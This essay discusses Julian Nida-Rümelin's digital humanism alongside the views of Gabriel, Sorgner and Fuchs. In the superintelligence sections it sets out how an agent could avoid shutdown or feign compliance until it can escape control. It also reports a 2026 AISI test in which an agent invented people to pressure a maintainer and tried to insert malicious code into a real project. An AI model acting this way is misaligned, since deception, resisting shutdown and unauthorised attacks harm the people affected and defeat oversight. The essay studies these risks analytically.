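Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue that no list of rules could capture moral judgement. People have to take account of requests, promises, the duties of their roles and the equal respect they owe everyone, and these can conflict. When a school is on fire, a teacher may have to choose between leading her class out and fetching her own child from the next room. In the interview with bidt, Nida-Rümelin says that no higher principle can weigh these considerations for anyone, though people should still try to restrict as few moral values as possible.

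The book argues that a person in a real dilemma is guilty whatever she does, whereas a computer delivers an unambiguous result. But people in dilemmas also end up doing one thing, and a program can report that every option breaks a duty. The program may not feel guilty afterwards, so the argument again depends on whether machines feel anything. Today's chatbots can also discuss the teacher's choice without a complete list of rules, because they learn from examples of how people reason. This doesn't make their advice good, but it weakens the case that they cannot give any.

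### Ethics in software teams and the Ethics Council

As a practical step, he proposes getting developers to weigh reasons while they work. This was the aim of the project he led at bidt with Alexander Pretschner, "Ethics in Agile Software Development", or EDAP after its method, Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes. Agile teams build software in short cycles and decide in each one what to do next.

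Jan Gogoll and his co-authors argue that the codes of conduct many companies rely on are too vague to guide anyone. They say developers then pick the rules that suit them, grow indifferent, justify their choices afterwards or trust their gut. bidt's *Ethical deliberation for agile software processes* describes the alternative, a scheme that helps a team set out the ethical side of a design decision and give reasons that others can check. For instance, a team building a shift planner might have to discuss whether managers should see how often each employee declines extra work.

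In *Empowered and Embedded* (2021), Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues argue that agile work suits this because many companies already use it, its flat hierarchies encourage people to think for themselves, and existing teams give them a place to talk. Their conclusions rest on argument, and a trial comparing teams with and without the scheme would be better evidence that it changes the software. They also acknowledge in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) that the scheme is limited, because others in a company have made many decisions before developers get their task. For example, the team with the shift planner can hide a column from managers, but it probably can't refuse to build the planner.

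The German Ethics Council applied similar ideas to public policy in *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"), published in March 2023 while Nida-Rümelin was vice-chair. For medicine, schools, public debate and public administration, the Council asks whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces human authorship. It concludes that AI must not replace people, and warns that people tend to follow a machine's recommendations too readily, so the machine may in practice be making all the decisions that an official signs. The statement shows that a varied group of experts could agree on much of Nida-Rümelin's approach, but it isn't independent support for digital humanism because he helped to write it.

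### Markus Gabriel's case for moral AI

In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence") in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, argues that people can and should build AI that makes them morally better (Gabriel, 2026). In his view, ethics begins when people learn to express their feelings, because only then can they tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. People express feelings mostly in language, often without noticing how much they reveal. A couple arguing about who takes out the rubbish, for example, are also arguing about how they feel. Language models find patterns in what people write, so people can use them to learn things about themselves that they had missed.

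Gabriel regards philosophers' attempts to set permanent limits to AI as desperate incantations. He also wants an ethics that engineers can translate into software, which Nida-Rümelin considers impossible. *Does the world even exist?* (Lüber, 2026) sums up Gabriel's position as "ethics with AI" instead of an "ethics of AI".

The weakest part of the case is the claim that AI systems "know" people better than all psychotherapists and social scientists combined. The extract offers no evidence for it, and knowing what someone feels is different from knowing what they ought to do. Gabriel himself observes that chatbots are geared toward keeping users talking, which encourages flattery of people who need correcting.

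Still, Nida-Rümelin and Gabriel disagree less than they seem to. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister, thinks about the answer and then apologises, she has weighed a reason and acted on it, which by Nida-Rümelin's definition makes her the author of the apology. He would have grounds to object if she stopped thinking and did whatever the chatbot advised. According to the headline of Bos's report on a debate in Cologne in June 2026, *Kant war ein Schwachkopf* ("Kant was an imbecile"), Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. Gabriel's own article is more moderate and proposes that AI help people to improve. A person who takes advice from even a very good moral adviser is still responsible for what she does.

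## His case against superintelligence and transhumanism

### Silicon Valley ideology

Nida-Rümelin's objections to thinking machines are also political. He believes the technology industry spreads a false picture of human beings together with a promise of salvation, and he calls this combination Silicon Valley ideology. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who admit the label is somewhat simplistic, trace the promise to the Puritans' hope of creating a community of the righteous, free of sin. In the modern version, software engineers take God's place as creators, and AI is supposed to bring a digital paradise in which everything is transparent, connected and unambiguous. In this ideology, the humanist wish to improve people's lives turns into a wish to leave human beings behind.

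The Düsseldorf keynote also covers economics. According to HeiCAD's abstract, a libertarian faith in a pure global market merges with Friedrich Nietzsche's vision of the superhuman. The abstract also notes an apparent contradiction, since the ideology undermines people's sense of being responsible agents while transhumanism revives old fantasies of omnipotence. These ideas are more compatible than they seem, because someone who sees a person as a machine can also imagine rebuilding the machine without limit. Nida-Rümelin answers that only human beings bear responsibility and that they have to design technology humanely.

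The label covers several beliefs that people can hold separately, so refuting one does not refute the others. A libertarian may not want to live forever, and many people who expect superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field) want governments to intervene.

### What optimists and pessimists have in common

In his 2021 essay for the Drucker Forum, Nida-Rümelin argues that utopians and prophets of doom both wrongly assume that digital technology will determine how people live. He replies that people develop the technology and decide how to use it, and that its momentum is not unstoppable. His example is Germany's decision to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

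The example shows only that one country, not humanity as a whole, can turn away from an advanced technology, since other countries went on building reactors. Nida-Rümelin also writes that progress towards fusion reactors had halted for the time being, but German fusion research continued. Steering AI would take agreement among many governments and companies, each of which might gain by going ahead alone.

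However, he does not want to stop AI. He and Weidenfeld describe digital humanism as friendly to technology and not meant to hold back progress. The essay lists benefits he hopes for, including higher productivity, more careful use of natural resources and more participation in democracy. Similarly, the book says that Henry Ford hailed machinery as a "new messiah" that would bring peace and prosperity, and that although such hopes never came true, older inventions often made life better. This is in some tension with the nuclear example, in which a country did hold back a technology. Nida-Rümelin can consistently defend both positions, but he then needs to say when a technology is dangerous enough to stop.

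### The argument against superintelligence

The book's introduction mentions several people who warn that machines could surpass human beings and escape their control. They include the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Thomas Metzinger, next to Daniel H. Wilson, who wrote the novel *Robopocalypse*. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not examine these warnings there. They go on to describe strong AI as a modern animism, and their definition of strong AI includes the claim that software pursues goals. This suggests the following argument:

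1. Software has no mind and only simulates one. (He states this, about present technology.)
2. Only something with a mind can pursue goals. (His definition of strong AI implies this.)
3. So software has no aims of its own. (He comes close to stating this. When a navigation system tells a driver to turn right, he and Weidenfeld think it a mystification to credit the system with an intention.)
4. So no machine will turn against humanity. (This is an inference from his position.)
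5. So the danger lies with the people who own and use machines. (He states that people alone are responsible, but using this as an answer to warnings about superintelligence is again an inference.)

The worry about owners is clearest in the book's discussion of the film *RoboCop* (2014). The company OmniCorp rebuilds Alex, an injured policeman, as a cyborg because it hopes a likeable cyborg will persuade the public to accept armed robots. Alex hesitates before he shoots, which the company regards as a defect, so it gives him a visor that lets the software take over in combat and a chip that makes him believe he is still deciding. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld stress that the machine is controlled by a company whose only goal is profit.

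One difficulty is that the argument starts from present technology, while the warnings concern future systems. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that software might one day have a mind, so they cannot rule out a future machine with aims of its own, even in their sense of "aims".

### Goals without a mind

A larger difficulty is that the standard argument for AI risk does not require machines to have minds at all. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, set it out in German three years before *Digitaler Humanismus* appeared. Metzinger was one of the six authors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

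1. General intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many unfamiliar surroundings. A superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, including scientific creativity and social skills. It might or might not be conscious.
2. An intelligent system could have almost any goal. It would be a mistake to expect it to care about ethics just because it is clever.
3. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, learning more and acquiring resources.
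4. So a superintelligence whose goal gave no weight to the welfare of people and animals would harm them whenever that was useful.

"Goal" here describes how a system behaves. A chess program keeps finding moves that lead to a win, and finds another plan when its opponent blocks one, though it has no wish to win. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep an online shop running. If someone switches the agent off, the shop may go down, so an agent that compares plans has a reason to prefer those in which nobody can switch it off, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owners.

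Nida-Rümelin's argument rules out goals only in the sense that involves intentions and an understanding of reasons. He may be right that software has none of these, but it doesn't follow that software is harmless. A virus has no intentions either, and it can be dangerous. He and Weidenfeld use this comparison themselves when they explain Metzinger's fear, likening runaway software to a large, uncontrollable virus.

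Even if Nida-Rümelin is right that no algorithm can match human reasoning, a system would not have to match people at everything to be hard to control. It might be enough for it to be better than people at finding security holes and at persuasion.

Mannino and colleagues also discuss the suggestion that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. They answer that it would foresee this and behave as its makers wanted until it had found a way to reduce the risk.

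The paper is closer to digital humanism than the book's brief mention of Metzinger would suggest. It argues that technology is only a means and that what matters is how people use it. It denies that there is a "ghost in the machine" with a true goal of its own, and it holds the builders of a superintelligence solely responsible for the system's main goals. It calls for more safety research and more international cooperation, with the particle physics laboratory CERN as a model. It opposes a ban on risky research, arguing that this would drive the work to countries with lower standards. These positions do not treat technology as fate or resemble a libertarian faith in markets.

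The argument has its own weakness, because Mannino and colleagues assume that a rational AI strives for exactly what its goal function specifies. Developers of today's language models do not write such a goal into them. They train the models on text and then reward certain answers, without knowing exactly what tendencies will result. A model with mixed tendencies may never pursue one goal as ruthlessly as Mannino and colleagues imagine, but it may also acquire goals that nobody intended.

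The authors refer to a survey of a hundred much-cited AI researchers, most of whom thought machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by 2050. They do not claim that disaster is certain, but they argue that expensive precautions can be worthwhile even against an unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough. Nida-Rümelin's objection to optimisation does not apply to this argument, because funding safety research violates nobody's rights.

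### An attack during a test

In July 2026 an AI agent caused trouble of this kind on a small scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it did so while looking for a way to complete the exercise.

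AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions against real targets in ten runs. Anthropic (2026) described four similar cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, re-examined why the model attacked. AISI's first report had already named several causes: the exercise was hard, the agent kept trying new routes, and nobody had told it not to trick people, because it had not been clear until then that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI could not yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

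The agent was far from a superintelligence, and AISI could not be certain when the agent was treating its surroundings as real. But the attack fit the pattern that the standard argument describes. The agent had a task, met obstacles and found a harmful way around them. Explaining what it did does not require knowing whether it was conscious.

Nida-Rümelin could reply that human decisions and mistakes were behind all of it. Anthropic built the model and gave AISI access to it. AISI connected it to the internet, switched off the developer's safety filters and did not monitor the runs live. In some runs, the task description wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. By his account, people must answer for the consequences.

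That is a good reply to anyone who wants to blame the model, but it does not settle the question of control. AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody chose the deception, and AISI did not anticipate how far it would go. Unlike OmniCorp, AISI is a public institute that was trying to make AI safer. If careful people with good intentions cannot predict what their tools will do, they have yet to achieve human control. Nida-Rümelin's insistence on responsibility gives them a reason to work on it but not a method for achieving it.

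### The case against transhumanism

Some transhumanists hope that technology will let them escape death, and the American foundation Alcor offers to preserve people's brains in case someone can later revive them in a new body. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld contrast this with a humanist tradition that runs from Aristotle, who advised seeking the mean between extremes, to the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who praised human creativity. This tradition wants people to develop their abilities within the limits of human nature, while transhumanists keep the ideal of shaping oneself but drop those limits. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see a forerunner of transhumanism in Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, who does not have to take anyone else into account.

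They also call the wish for immortality regressive and narcissistic, because growing up includes accepting that one will die. This objection is weak because it concerns why people want immortality, not whether it would be bad for them to have it. They themselves remark that fantasies of omnipotence, such as the dream of flying, have often led to useful inventions.

The appeal to natural limits is more serious, but the limits are hard to locate. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld count glasses, hearing aids and artificial legs as early steps towards the cyborg and do not object to them. They also see the benefit of technology that would let paralysed people move a robotic body by thought. Authorship would be a clearer test than natural limits. Alex's chip fails this test because it bypasses his judgement and hides this from him. An implant that helped a forgetful woman keep track of her own plans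 might pass, even if it gave her a better memory than any human has ever had.

### Sorgner's defence of transhumanism

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome, defends a moderate transhumanism. In a 2023 article in zur debatte, the magazine of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, he describes its central idea as using technology to widen people's limits and so improve their chances of a flourishing life. He finds mind uploading (transferring a personality to a computer) highly implausible. He also denies that transhumanists are uniformly libertarian.

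Sorgner argues that human beings have always been cyborgs. The word is short for "cybernetic organism", and "cybernetic" comes from the Greek for a ship's steersman. Parents steer their children by teaching them language, which he regards as an upgrade. But if learning to talk makes someone a cyborg, the word is so broad that we can infer little about brain implants from the fact that everyone is one.

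He answers four charges:

| Charge | Sorgner's reply |
|---|---|
| Totalitarianism: the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote of Nietzschean breeding fantasies | Transhumanism has no binding dogmas, and its leading figures range from libertarians to social liberals |
| "Vampire capitalism" that ignores future generations | Better living conditions lower birth rates, and innovation can help against climate change without authoritarian measures |
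| Anthropocentrism, or caring only about human beings | Most transhumanists want to extend the status of persons to some non-human beings |
| Injustice: the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world | The state should collect personal data, sell it to companies in anonymous form and use the profit for purposes such as public health insurance |

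The proposal about data shows that transhumanism can be separated from libertarianism, but not that the two have been separated in Silicon Valley, which is Nida-Rümelin's subject. It also conflicts with his defence of people's right to control information about themselves. It only partly answers the charge of injustice, because public health insurance might not pay for enhancements that the rich could buy.

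Sorgner and Nida-Rümelin disagree most deeply about changing human nature. Sorgner sees no moral merit in "genetic roulette" and thinks people should actively improve on evolution. Nida-Rümelin writes in the 2021 essay that people should not try to fundamentally change their human characteristics.

Sorgner's article does not mention Nida-Rümelin. Nida-Rümelin was due to speak at the conference where Sorgner gave his talk, so the two could have debated the matter in person. According to zur debatte's *Mensch werden* (2023), duties at his new university in Berlin kept Nida-Rümelin away. Vogt and Frankenreiter's book from the conference, also titled *Mensch werden*, includes contributions by both men.

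Markus Vogt, one of the book's editors, answered Sorgner directly. In *Kritik des Post- und Transhumanismus*, Vogt (2023) uses the term transhumanism only for interventions that go beyond restoring the abilities of a healthy person, which excludes an ordinary hearing aid. This distinction is more useful than Sorgner's broad definition of a cyborg, but vaccination is a hard case for it, since a vaccine gives healthy people a protection they did not have before.

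### Fuchs's "radical" digital humanism

Christian Fuchs, a media scholar at the University of Paderborn, shares much of Nida-Rümelin's outlook. In *Grundlagen einer Ethik des Radikalen Digitalen Humanismus*, Fuchs denies that machines have feelings, morality or any grasp of meaning, and he calls technological determinism an ideology. He also criticizes the historian Yuval Noah Harari for presenting the replacement of human beings as inevitable. Nida-Rümelin uses the phrase "homo deus", which is also the title of a book by Harari, for the kind of self-deification he condemns.

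Fuchs differs in focusing on class and ownership. Drawing on Karl Marx and the media economist Dallas Smythe, he argues that people who use social networks are working without pay. Their posts, contacts and data let a platform sell targeted advertising, and the owners keep the profit. "Exploitation" is a strong word for this, since users also get a service they want. But Fuchs is right that a few companies have gained great power. He calculates that the six largest digital companies took in $857.5 billion in 2019, about as much as the combined economic output of the 22 least developed countries. He wants public broadcasters and co-operatives owned by their users and workers to run internet platforms.

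Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge the economic side in their preface, where they contrast a market-driven American strategy with a Chinese one that serves state control, and hope for a more humane third way in Europe. But they mainly criticize a set of beliefs. Fuchs explains why Silicon Valley companies could still make money by tracking their users even if all their executives gave up transhumanism.

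Fuchs does not mention Nida-Rümelin in that essay. *Klaus Fuchs-Kittowskis Radikaler Digitaler Humanismus* (Fuchs, 2026) cites Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld in a list of authors who use the term "digital humanism", but then sets out Fuchs's own version without discussing theirs. Fuchs may not see them as opponents, since *What Is Digital Humanism?* (Fuchs, 2022) calls on all humanists to work together against new forms of fascism.

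His remedy would change who profits from digital technology and who can set its aims. It would not by itself make AI agents controllable, since one tried to deceive a software maintainer in a test that a public institute was running.
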